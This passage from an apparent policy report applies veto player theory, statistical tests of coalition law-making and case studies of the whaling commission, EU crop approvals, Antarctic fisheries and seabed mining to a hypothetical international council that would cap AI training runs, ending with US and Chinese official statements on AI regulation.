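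Members of a real council would also hold different information about the risks. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) found that groups pooled their members' information better under majority rule with a right of veto than under unanimity. Under unanimity, any vote against a proposal blocks it, but a separate veto lets members vote no to register a doubt and keep the veto for stronger objections. A council could adopt this rule without taking away any member's veto, though governments might use the veto at every opportunity.

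In most of these experiments, delay only wastes money. Supporters of a pause would say that waiting has value because researchers can use the time to learn whether larger models are safe. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) considers committees dividing a sum that may grow if they wait. These committees can err by settling when waiting would pay or by waiting when it would not. Eraslan and Merlo had already shown in theory that committees under majority rule are prone to settling too early, since members of today's majority may be left out of a later, larger deal. The 2022 paper extends the theory to people who dislike risk. A committee that would wait under majority rule would also wait under unanimity, but the reverse is not always true.

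The 17-point gap in Miller and Vanberg's experiment cost the students money because the £20 shrank after every failure to agree. The same reluctance to agree could be worthwhile for a council if useful evidence was on its way. The students knew how much they would lose by delaying, whereas governments would have to estimate the effects of a delay and might disagree even about whether it was harmful.

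## Statistical studies of governments and the European Union

Outside the laboratory, researchers must estimate what the members of a group want and then count what the group does. Most tests of veto player theory look at coalition governments, in which several parties share office and each can in principle block a law. Western Europe has had many such governments, and parties publish their positions before elections.

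### Labour laws in fifteen countries

Tsebelis carried out the best-known test himself in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, using an encyclopedia of labour law and the legal database of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) gives the total as 75 laws, or about five per country.

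For each government he measured the ideological range, the distance between its leftmost and rightmost parties on a left-right scale. The parties' positions came mainly from experts' judgements and stayed fixed over the whole period. A single-party government has a range of zero, and parties in the middle of a coalition do not affect its range, in line with the absorption rule.

Governments with a wider ideological range passed fewer significant laws. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) reports that the most diverse government passed about one fewer on average than a single-party government. That is a noticeable difference when a country passes only five in a decade. Governments also passed more laws if they stayed in office longer or differed more from their predecessors.

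The theory also implies that governments with a small range should vary more in how many laws they pass, because a wide range rules out most changes while a small one only permits them. Suppose half of all single-party governments want new laws and pass four each, the rest pass none, and every divided coalition passes one. Single-party governments then average two laws, only one more than coalitions, even though those that wanted new laws passed four times as many as the coalitions did. Tsebelis therefore tested whether governments with a small range varied more, as well as whether the averages differed.

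Ganghof doubts that the result is robust. Much of it comes from four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and without them the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Three of the four held office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws. A defender of the theory could reply that it predicts a few very productive single-party governments, so leaving them out discards relevant evidence. But with so few cases, the effect of unity is hard to separate from that of long tenure.

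### A test with 5,600 reforms

Angelova and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset of about 5,600 reforms to social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 Western European countries over twenty years from the mid-1980s. The average was 17.7 reforms per country per year. They found the reforms in more than 1,000 country reports, mostly by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. They took parties' positions from election manifestos, so a party's score could change over time.

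Across all governments, ideological range made no clear difference to the number of reforms per year. The result was different for minimal winning cabinets, in which every party's votes are necessary for a parliamentary majority. An oversized cabinet can lose at least one party and still pass a law, and a minority cabinet needs votes from the opposition. The table shows the change in reforms per year for each extra unit of range. The most divided government in the data had a range of about 4.5 units.

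| Governments | Change in reforms per year | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −0.3 | −1.4 to 0.7 |
| Minimal winning cabinets | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| Minority and oversized cabinets | +0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |

Among minimal winning cabinets, an increase in range from zero to near the top of the observed values meant 5.6 fewer reforms a year, or about 32 per cent of the average. Tsebelis had already found the same pattern in his study of labour laws, where his estimate was negative for every type of government but statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. His earlier result makes it less likely that Angelova and colleagues found the pattern just by trying enough subgroups.

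Governments also made more reforms when demand for change was greater. They made about three or four more in a year when the economy shrank. The predicted number rose from about 18 to 25 a year as a government's distance from its predecessors went from the smallest in the data to the largest.

A count of reforms does not show how far policy moved. It would score ten increases of 5 per cent in an AI council's training cap as ten changes and a single hundredfold increase as one. The theory concerns the possible size of a change, so a count tests it only indirectly. The size of a change is easier to measure for spending. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Tsebelis and Eric Chang of 19 rich countries from 1973 to 1990, which found fewer budgetary changes where veto players were further apart.

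Other tests have given the theory less support. Research on significant Irish bills between 1949 and 2000 found that ideological range had only a marginal effect. Bernhard Boockmann studied whether 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 International Labour Organization conventions, and found no support for the theory. Of these tests, his is the closest to an AI treaty, because each state decides whether to accept an international commitment. However, it concerns veto players within countries, not votes between them. Even a government whose parties are deeply divided may also find it easy to ratify a convention if its laws already meet the standard.

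### Unanimity and majority voting in the European Union

The European Union's Council of Ministers is a better comparison for a council of states. Tsebelis points out that its members completed the single market within five years of the Single European Act of 1987, which ended their informal vetoes.

The timing fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of the voting rule. Every government had to agree to the Act, and a government that opposed a single market would have had little reason to give up its veto. The governments had probably come to want similar things before they changed the rule, and that alone would have made laws easier to pass.

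The Union's enlargement from 15 to 25 members raises a similar difficulty. By Tsebelis's count, 8.2 per cent of the possible coalitions among 15 members could pass a decision under the Nice Treaty, compared with 3.6 per cent among 25. The required share of the weighted votes rose only from 71 to 72 per cent, so the percentage of winning coalitions fell mostly because lopsided splits are rarer in larger groups. For example, the chance that at least 72 per cent of coin tosses come up heads is about 6 per cent with 15 tosses and about 2 per cent with 25.

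These percentages do not account for preferences. Tsebelis could not estimate whether the new members widened the core, because they had not yet taken part in the Union's decisions. The count therefore does not show that enlargement reduced the number of laws or delayed them.

The negotiations at Nice also show how states design a voting rule when all of them must accept it. Under the treaty, a decision needed enough weighted votes, a majority of states, and states with at least 62 per cent of the population. Tsebelis explains that different governments were attached to different criteria, so they adopted all three, to their collective disadvantage. The two additions made little difference, ruling out only 712 of about 1.2 million winning coalitions among 25 states. Extra criteria might matter more in an AI council. If a decision also needed the support of states with two-thirds of the world's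 advanced chips, for instance, a single country could end up with a veto.

Member states changed the Union's own constitutional arrangements in 1987, 1991, 1997 and 2001, even though each change needed every government's consent. Treaty negotiations cover many subjects at once, so linking issues may have helped governments agree.

### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof questions what statistical tests of the theory can establish, even with more data. The study of labour laws used a party's general left-right position to measure what it wanted on working hours and conditions, although the two may be quite different. He suspects that if the results had contradicted the theory, researchers would have blamed this crude measure and kept the theory. He concludes that the test could not have refuted the theory and so cannot confirm it.

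A party's preferences also depend on what it expects a policy to achieve, and an outside event can change many parties' preferences at once. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player made smaller cuts. Tsebelis noted that the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain, and inferred that party ideology no longer mattered once a government had decided to act.

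Ganghof argues that this doesn't explain why left-wing parties decided to cut taxes for the rich. He thinks finance ministers had changed their minds about the effects of high tax rates. If so, other veto players in the same country may have changed their minds too, in which case the number of vetoes would be irrelevant. Even in Australia, the government needed another veto player's consent, because the Senate could have rejected the tax changes.

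Another objection is that researchers have so much freedom in deciding who counts as a veto player that almost any outcome fits the theory. For example, when the British government made concessions on pension reform, one researcher explained them by dividing the government into several veto players. Ganghof also warns that published indices include anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so one of them will probably correlate with whatever a researcher is studying.

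Tsebelis limits this freedom with a fixed procedure. He lists the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, replaces an institution with its governing parties if they have a stable majority there, and then removes any veto player that the others absorb. He still has to make some choices himself. He counts every party in an oversized cabinet because overruling a partner could break up the government. He ignores opposition parties under a minority cabinet because such cabinets usually sit in the political centre and can find allies on either side.

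The results from Angelova and colleagues cast doubt on both choices. They cite a model by Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini that performed considerably better once it counted opposition parties that support a minority cabinet. The correction is sensible because a minority cabinet needs those parties' votes. But if researchers change the list of veto players whenever the original one fails, they face the problem Ganghof describes.

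His remaining objection is that veto players with the same formal power may use it differently. An opposition party may reject a proposal it prefers to the status quo because voters would credit the government, whereas a small coalition partner may accept a slightly worse policy to stay in office.

Ganghof expresses this as a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a member will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. In the basic theory the ratio is 1, so the council member whose ideal point is 25 accepts anything up to 26 when the cap is 24. With a ratio of 0.6, it refuses anything above 25.6. With ratios above 1, members can agree to change even a cap in the core. If the cap is 27 and the members at 25 and 26 both have a ratio of 1.2, they will accept an increase to 27.2, which the member at 28 also wants.

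Small parties and independents have held the deciding votes in Australia's Senate for most of the period since 1962. They have no realistic chance of governing, so they gain little by making the government fail, and they take care not to look obstructive. A major opposition party with the same votes might block far more. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) study 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, and argue that institutions with equal veto power differ systematically in how much they constrain governments.

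### Proposals that nobody makes

Even if every government's preferences were known perfectly, voting records would be misleading, because a government that expects a veto usually makes no proposal. Suppose the council of three has settled on a cap of 26. The member at 28 knows that the others would refuse an increase, so it does not ask for one. After ten years the minutes contain no vetoes, as they would if all three members were happy with 26. If the council also adopted two technical amendments in that time, its success rate would be 100 per cent.

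Measures of speed have a similar flaw, since researchers can time only the proposals that officials make. Under unanimity, officials may propose only what every government already accepts, and such proposals pass quickly. If the council switches to majority voting, officials may propose more ambitious measures. The average time to a decision could then rise even though the council was achieving more.

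Tsebelis counts laws, as do Angelova and colleagues. This avoids part of the problem, because the total is lower when a law is never proposed. But the total can also be low because nobody wanted a change. Angelova and colleagues partly allow for this by including recessions and each government's distance from its predecessors, though neither measures demand for a particular reform.

When a proposal does fail, its sponsors may have miscounted. *LawMaking*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, recounts the Turkish parliament's 2003 vote on whether to admit American troops before the invasion of Iraq. Members voted 264 to 251 in favour, but the resolution failed because the constitution required a majority of those present. With 19 members abstaining, it needed 268 votes. Many members had assumed that it had passed and were already on planes home by the time its backers realised their mistake.

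Sponsors may also want their own proposals to fail. Ganghof cites research on parties that avoid compromise so that they can blame each other for the failure. A government on an AI council might propose a much lower cap mainly to make a rival veto it in public. Deadlock is easier to observe where the procedure forces a vote, as it does for European approvals of genetically modified crops.

### Applying the results to rival states

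A council that decides by unanimity is most like a minimal winning cabinet, since it can do nothing without each member's consent. The statistical evidence supports the theory best for cabinets of this type, but the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to a council. Even the most divided minimal winning cabinets were predicted to pass about 14 reforms a year, compared with 21 for the least divided. A cabinet deals with many subjects and can look for reforms that all its parties accept, whereas a council that sets only a training cap has nothing else to pass if its members disagree about the cap.

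Coalition partners have also chosen to govern together, and each loses office if the government falls. Rival states would join the same council because they have the chips or the laboratories, whether or not they trust each other. They may behave more like a government and its opposition, each refusing changes that would help it slightly but help its rival more. Their sacrifice ratios would then be below 1, and they would stall more often than the basic theory predicts.

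A crisis might help, as recessions seem to have done in Western Europe, but only if it changed the position of whichever member was blocking a decision. Voters can replace a deadlocked coalition with one that has fewer veto players, or veto players whose positions are closer together. An election in one member state may change that state's position on the council, but the state would keep its veto.

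Majority voting in the European Union depends on outvoted governments obeying laws they opposed. Courts can hold them to those laws, and they would lose access to a large market if they left. An AI council might have neither of these, so majority voting could help it reach decisions that are harder to enforce.

None of these studies tests whether vetoes help states trust a commitment. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common view that countries with more veto players are better able to commit to a policy but slower to adapt it. Supporters of a pause would value the ability to commit, but the studies of law-making measure only how hard it is to adapt policy.

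A single council would also be hard to study statistically. Angelova and colleagues had 291 observations, each covering one country in one year, whereas an AI council would add one a year and might go for years without a vote. To predict its decisions, researchers would have to estimate its members' positions beforehand, because it would be circular to infer them from the votes that the theory is supposed to explain.

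## Case reports: whaling, modified crops, Antarctic waters and the seabed

International bodies that restrict an activity in many countries are more like an AI council than national cabinets are. There are too few for a statistical test, but they differ in what happens when their members fail to agree.

| Body | Who can block a decision | What happens without one | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
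| International Whaling Commission | Any group with more than a quarter of the votes cast | Commercial catch limits stay at zero | Stall |
| European Union, on genetically modified crops | Any group large enough to deny the others a qualified majority | The European Commission decides | Stall until 2004, then imports approved one at a time, with cultivation still largely stalled |
| Antarctic marine commission (CCAMLR) | Any member | Fishing continues | One very large reserve, then a stall |
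| International Seabed Authority | Any member of its council, on mining rules | No rules, but after two years the council must consider an application anyway | Stall |

The whaling ban is the case most similar to a pause on AI scale-up. Governments adopted it as a temporary measure, promised to review it in light of scientific evidence, and have kept it for forty years.

### Whaling: a review date but no expiry date

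The 1946 treaty that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) aims to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. The IWC sets catch limits in a binding document called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), whereas passing a resolution takes a simple majority.

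In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The IWC, then with 14 members, refused because it preferred to regulate each species and stock separately, as its secretary recalled in an editorial (Gambell 1992, *Whither Whaling?*). On 23 July 1982, with 37 members present, it voted 25 to 7 for a ban (Reuters 1982). A witness told the U.S. Congress (1982) that the other five members had abstained. Abstentions evidently did not count towards the three-quarters majority required, because 25 is 78 per cent of the 32 votes cast but only 68 per cent of the members present. If two of the abstainers had voted no, the ban would have failed.

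The new paragraph, in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It required the IWC to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. The paragraph had no expiry date, so the ban would continue if the review came late or changed no one's position.

No single state has a veto under this rule, but each of the opposing camps can block the other. The table shows the main votes on changes to the Schedule. The 2005 figures come from the IWC's *The 'moratorium'* and the 2018 figures from Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

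| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero commercial catch limits | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% | Adopted |
| 2005 | Japan's plan to lift the ban under a management scheme | 23 | 29 | 5 | 44% | Failed |
| 2018 | Japan's plan for catch limits on healthy stocks | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | Failed |
| 2018 | A whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | Failed |
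| 2018 | Revised limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling | 58 | 7 | 5 | 89% | Adopted |

Japan's 2018 plan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast, so 24 of its 41 opponents would have had to change sides. The plan would also have lowered the majority for future changes from three-quarters to one-half. On that week's votes, Japan would still have lacked the support to resume whaling under the lower threshold, but its opponents would have won the sanctuary they wanted.

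The day before the vote on Japan's plan, members passed a declaration reaffirming the importance of the ban by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). This 60 per cent majority was easily enough to keep the ban but well short of the three-quarters needed to adopt it. If the 1982 decision had needed renewal by three-quarters of votes every few years, it would probably have lapsed by then.

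Proposals for small changes failed too. In 2005 and 2006, Japan asked the IWC to let its coastal communities catch 150 minke whales a year. Members refused both times, and they refused similar requests in 2012 and 2014. Members that want no commercial whaling have no reason to accept even a small catch, just as governments that want an indefinite pause on AI scale-up have no reason to accept even a small increase.

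Preferences are also sharply divided. Australia opposes commercial whaling as national policy, and a group of Latin American countries defends the ban. Norway, Iceland and a number of African and Caribbean states want catch limits based on the size of each stock. A few governments are in between. In 2018 Russia abstained on Japan's plan and urged members to seek consensus, while India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise on the voting rule.

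### Whether the scientific condition was met

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent over eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches, and missed the 1990 deadline. Gambell wrote in 1992 that the three-quarters of a million minke whales in the Antarctic, and those in the North Atlantic, should be able to sustain modest catches.

The procedure was cautious. It would allow no catch from a population below 54 per cent of its pre-hunting size, and its quotas would let populations grow to more than 70 per cent of that size. The committee recommended it unanimously, but the IWC declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the reasons for the refusal "were nothing to do with science, they were political".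 He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have committed the IWC to ending the ban.

A year later the IWC accepted the procedure. The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) describes it as completing the main scientific part of a future system for managing commercial whaling. But the same resolution bars use of the procedure until the whole system is in the Schedule, including inspectors, observers and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. This was a reasonable demand, since a government could accept the method for setting quotas and still doubt that whalers would obey them. The IWC had just learned that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales.

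Members then negotiated over the inspection system for more than a decade. In 2001 they had still not agreed on how many international observers to use, how to track ships, how quickly crews should report their catches, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, or who would pay. In 2004 the IWC's chairman proposed a package that would lift the ban on a fixed date and confine whaling to national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Some governments objected to the package's verification and animal welfare measures, and others objected to any link between the inspection system and an end to the ban. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse and recommended no further collective work.

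British statements show how the conditions for resuming whaling could multiply. Before the 1990 review, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, based his position on whether whale stocks could bear a resumption of hunting (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). By 1993 he also required a new inspection system and a much more humane method of killing before he would even discuss a resumption (Hansard 1993). He still rejected a permanent ban in principle, arguing that governments had set up the IWC to manage whaling, not abolish it. In 2026 the British government called commercial whaling unnecessarily cruel and said it was working to end it globally (*80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a statement from the environment department, Defra).

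Governments' aims already differed in 1982, though, before they had better science. The American witness who reported the vote to Congress described an end to commercial whaling as a long-standing US goal. The IWC's account lists both scientific uncertainty and differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling among the reasons for the ban. The promise of a review presumably made it easier for governments with different aims to support the same text.

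The IWC's membership also changed. Gambell noted in 1992 that its growth had brought in many countries with strongly conservationist policies, and the IWC now has 89 members. New members could have prevented the ban from being lifted even if no government had changed its mind.

By 1994 the IWC had accepted the main scientific work, but its members had never agreed on the means of enforcement, and for some of them neither would have been enough. Some of the science also remained unsettled, and in 2018 the European Union cited unresolved discrepancies in counts of Antarctic minke whales. New Zealand's argument in the same debate did not depend on such counts. Its delegate said the IWC had not failed to set catch limits, because it had set them at zero.

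An AI pause due to end once researchers had shown that larger models were safe could follow the same course. Some members might accept the technical results but demand better inspections, while others might object to automation or the concentration of power. If the treaty only required the council to *consider* an increase, any of these objections could keep the cap in place.

### Why the ban has lasted

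The three-quarters rule alone does not explain why the ban survived, because Japan's proposals in 2005 and 2018 failed to win even half the votes. In 2006 Japan and its allies won enough votes to pass a declaration on "normalizing" the IWC, but members rejected Japan's request for coastal whaling at the same meeting. The rule has done more to stop the ban's supporters from extending protection. The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary failed again at the 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, this time by four votes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Greenpeace complained that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not attended, but their votes would not have closed the gap.

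The ban has also been easier to keep because countries that strongly opposed it could avoid it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged formal objections, which exempted them, though Japan later withdrew its objection. Norway planned to catch 296 minke whales in 1993, 160 of them for commercial sale. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the ban, and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan hunted under scientific research permits, but the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme in 2014.

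A compromise proposed in 2010 would have dealt with several of these disputes at once. According to IWC (2010), the discussions were hardest over catch limits and international trade. Japan said it had agreed to cut its quota from 935 whales to 200 over ten years, and that the main obstacle was the demand to end its Antarctic hunt by a set date. The proposal shows why linking issues may not be enough to secure agreement. Some members wanted fewer whales killed and could have gained from the cut, but others would not formally approve a hunt they wanted to end.

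After its defeat in 2018, Japan got out of the deadlock by leaving the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* dates the withdrawal to 30 June 2019 and the return to commercial whaling to July. Japan's research whaling in the Southern Ocean ended at the same time, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. The IWC's catch limit stayed at zero throughout, but it now applied to one fewer whaling nation.

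Whaling is also a small industry. Mexico's delegate argued in 2018 that people were eating less and less whale meat, so most governments probably lose little from a ban. A pause on AI would restrain a fast-growing industry, and the governments that wanted to leave the pause might be among the most powerful.

The IWC can still reach agreement where fewer members object. Aboriginal communities in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and the Caribbean hunt whales under separate limits, which members used to renew by vote every few years. In 2012 members refused Greenland's request, then approved larger limits two years later. In 2018 the four governments proposed that the limits renew automatically if scientists found that circumstances had not changed and the hunt was harmless. Several Latin American states resisted, so the sponsors revised the proposal overnight to give the IWC a stronger power of review,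 and it passed by 58 votes to 7. This made renewal the default for aboriginal whaling, in the same week that members refused to change the default for commercial whaling.

In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, leaving the ban intact (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Iceland's government has announced a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters.

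### Genetically modified crops: officials inherit the decision

A company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union needs authorisation. After a safety assessment, the European Commission drafts a decision and the member governments vote on it. Approval and rejection each need a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of the population. If the governments reach neither, the Commission decides.

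Spanish farmers grow modified maize on a large scale, while Austria and Hungary have long opposed its cultivation. Germany has often abstained, and because its population is large, its abstentions make a qualified majority for or against much harder to reach.

The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would prevent further approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing products. Together they held 30 of the 87 weighted votes at the time, and 26 were enough to block a decision.

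Under the law, an application that governments blocked went to the Commission for a decision, but in practice the Commission let applications wait. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 its panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect and had caused undue delay. The law's default favoured a decision, but it worked only if officials were willing to use it against a determined group of governments.

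The Union adopted its new labelling and tracing rules in 2003. In May 2004, after ministers had again failed to reach a qualified majority, the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for sale as food. It went on to approve many imported products in the same way, one application at a time. As in the whaling case, many governments kept voting no after the Union had met a condition for ending the halt, but their votes could not maintain the halt once the Commission was prepared to approve products without a qualified majority.

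In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed the cultivation of a modified maize known as 1507, five supported it and four abstained. The opponents fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject the crop, so the Commission could have approved it, but did not. A 2015 law settled part of the dispute without requiring a common answer, by letting each country prohibit cultivation on its own territory. Seventeen countries soon used the law, as did regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom.

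A country can keep a modified crop out of its own fields by banning it. A similar opt-out would do little for a training cap, because a country that bans large training runs remains exposed to models trained elsewhere.

The restart in 2004 has at least two explanations besides the voting procedure. The new laws may have made the Commission more confident that it could defend an approval, and the trade complaint of 2003 gave it more reason to avoid further delay. Both influenced the Commission, which held the power to decide by default. If an AI treaty sent deadlocked decisions to a scientific panel, governments and companies would probably try to influence the panel.

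### Antarctic waters: fishing continues unless everyone agrees

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has managed fishing in the Southern Ocean since 1982. Its 27 members, including the European Union, decide matters of substance by consensus, so each has a veto. If they cannot agree to protect an area, fishing there continues under the existing catch limits.

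CCAMLR members agreed in 2009 to aim for a network of marine reserves by 2012, but they missed the deadline. Australia, New Zealand, the United States and many European governments wanted large reserves. Russia and China doubted the scientific case and worried about losing access to fishing grounds. At a special meeting in 2013, Russia questioned whether CCAMLR had the legal authority to create the reserves.

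In October 2016 the members agreed to protect about 1.55 million square kilometres of the Ross Sea region. The reserve took effect in December 2017 and bans commercial fishing in nearly three-quarters of its area. To reach consensus, its sponsors accepted zones where some fishing or research catches could continue. They also accepted that the reserve would expire in 2052, after 35 years, unless members agree by consensus to keep it.

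Until 2052 any member can block the reserve's abolition, but after that any member can end it by refusing to renew it, as with a training cap that expires. A state that expected to want the fish in several decades gave up much less than it would have under a permanent reserve.

Vetoes and defaults may not fully explain the agreement. American and New Zealand diplomats had lobbied Russia and China for years, and the reserve changed where boats could fish for toothfish, a valuable deep-water species, without reducing the overall catch limit. Members have found it much harder to agree on more reserves. By the end of their 2025 meeting, they had failed to agree on those proposed for East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula.

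Rules for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, show the effect of an expiry date within a single fishery. One rule closes the main fishery once the season's catch reaches 620,000 tonnes, and it stays in force until members replace it. Another rule spread that catch over several areas, but it had an expiry date and lapsed after members failed to renew it in 2024. In the following season ships could concentrate in the best grounds, and the fishery reached the total limit for the first time and closed early. The same members held vetoes over both rules, but only the rule with an expiry date lapsed. An AI treaty could likewise keep its cap but lose the inspections that supported it, if the inspections had an end date and the cap did not.

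Members may also disagree about the default. In 2021 Russia refused to accept a catch limit for toothfish near South Georgia, a British-administered island. The United States argued that the fishery had to close if members agreed no limit, but Britain issued licences anyway. A treaty on training runs would need to specify whether developers could proceed if members reached no decision.

### The seabed: a deadline that nobody used

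The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Companies have explored there for metal-rich nodules but need further permission to mine them commercially. The Authority's 36-member council must adopt the rules for commercial mining by consensus, so any member can hold them up.

A clause in a 1994 agreement was meant to prevent endless delay. A state that intends to sponsor a mining application can ask the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan anyway. The Pacific island state of Nauru used this clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and the deadline fell on 9 July 2023.

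The council did not finish the mining code in time. Shortly before and after the deadline, it declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules, and it set 2025 as a new target. Governments disagreed over whether the clause obliged the council to approve an application or only to examine one. The council did not have to settle the question, because no application for commercial mining had arrived. It ended its July 2025 session still without a mining code.

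Members had meanwhile moved further apart. More than 35 states had called for a ban, a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while Nauru and some others wanted the rules finished so that mining could begin. An application to mine would also have come under a different voting rule. States favouring a pause could block the mining rules with one vote, but if the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the council's interest groups, or chambers.

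It is hard to say how much of the stall the consensus rule caused. The technology was still unproven at commercial scale, the price of the metals was uncertain, and the company may not have been ready to apply in 2023. In April 2025 its American subsidiary applied instead to the United States, which has never joined the Authority and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. A company or country that can get permission elsewhere may not need to win a vote in a deadlocked body.

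### How much the defaults explain

In the whaling and Antarctic cases, the outcome largely followed the default. The whaling ban continued, and so did fishing in the proposed reserves, because nobody could assemble the votes to change either. Both defaults operate without a decision. The European and seabed procedures instead required a body to approve something over strong opposition, and that body could delay. Drafters who want to guarantee an increase in the training cap after a deadlock would therefore do better to write the new figure into the treaty than to instruct officials to approve one.

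None of the four bodies collapsed, though some of their rules lapsed or came to bind fewer members. This may partly reflect selection, since a body that collapsed early would be less well known. Each arrangement also left governments ways around its rules, which may have helped it survive. Whaling states could object or leave, European governments could ban crops at home, and fishing fleets could move to other waters. Governments with these options had less reason to destroy the agreement. Similar options could defeat the purpose of an AI council, because one exempt country could train the model that the others had agreed to prevent.

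Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a default from the effects of everything else that differs between them. The Antarctic krill rules come closest to a controlled comparison, because the members, vetoes and fishery were the same but the expiry date differed. But the rule that lapsed governed where ships could fish, while the one that survived governed how much they could catch, so members may have cared more about one than the other.

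## Official statements: how far apart the likely veto holders stand

Estimates of where governments would stand on a training cap have to come mainly from what their leaders and ministries say in public, because no council has ever voted on one. Whaling governments, by contrast, revealed their preferences by voting on much the same question for decades. The United States and China matter most because they are far ahead of everyone else in AI. As of December 2026, neither appears to have proposed a limit on training computation.

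### The United States

On 19 November, President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly rejected wide-reaching international governance, arguing that it could hold the United States back in its race with China.

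The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

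These statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by an international body but would accept some that the two governments wrote themselves. A council that could refuse a training run would look much more like such a body. His concern about value also gives him a reason to oppose a cap, since investors in AI companies are partly betting on larger models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations for the talks with China, stated the aim more clearly on 20 November: "We must stay ahead." He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. A cap at the size of the largest training run so far would stop the leader and let the follower catch up, so a government that wants to keep its lead could oppose one even if it thought larger models were dangerous.

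The Trump administration does try to limit China's computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At home Trump wants more data centres, and he has said he will not let American companies build them abroad. His government therefore accepts limits on scale when they apply to others, so its position on a shared cap is harder to infer than its speeches suggest.

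### China

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, about calls by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and others to slow AI development. The reporter also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security. Guo called for open and inclusive development and warned against threat narratives and malicious competition, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

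NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* presents the reply as a rejection of the slowdown, while ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents it as an answer to the demand that Washington hold China back. The quoted remarks do not mention the pace of development, so they are poor evidence that China would veto a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, separately called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", objecting that restrictions could serve to limit China's progress in particular.

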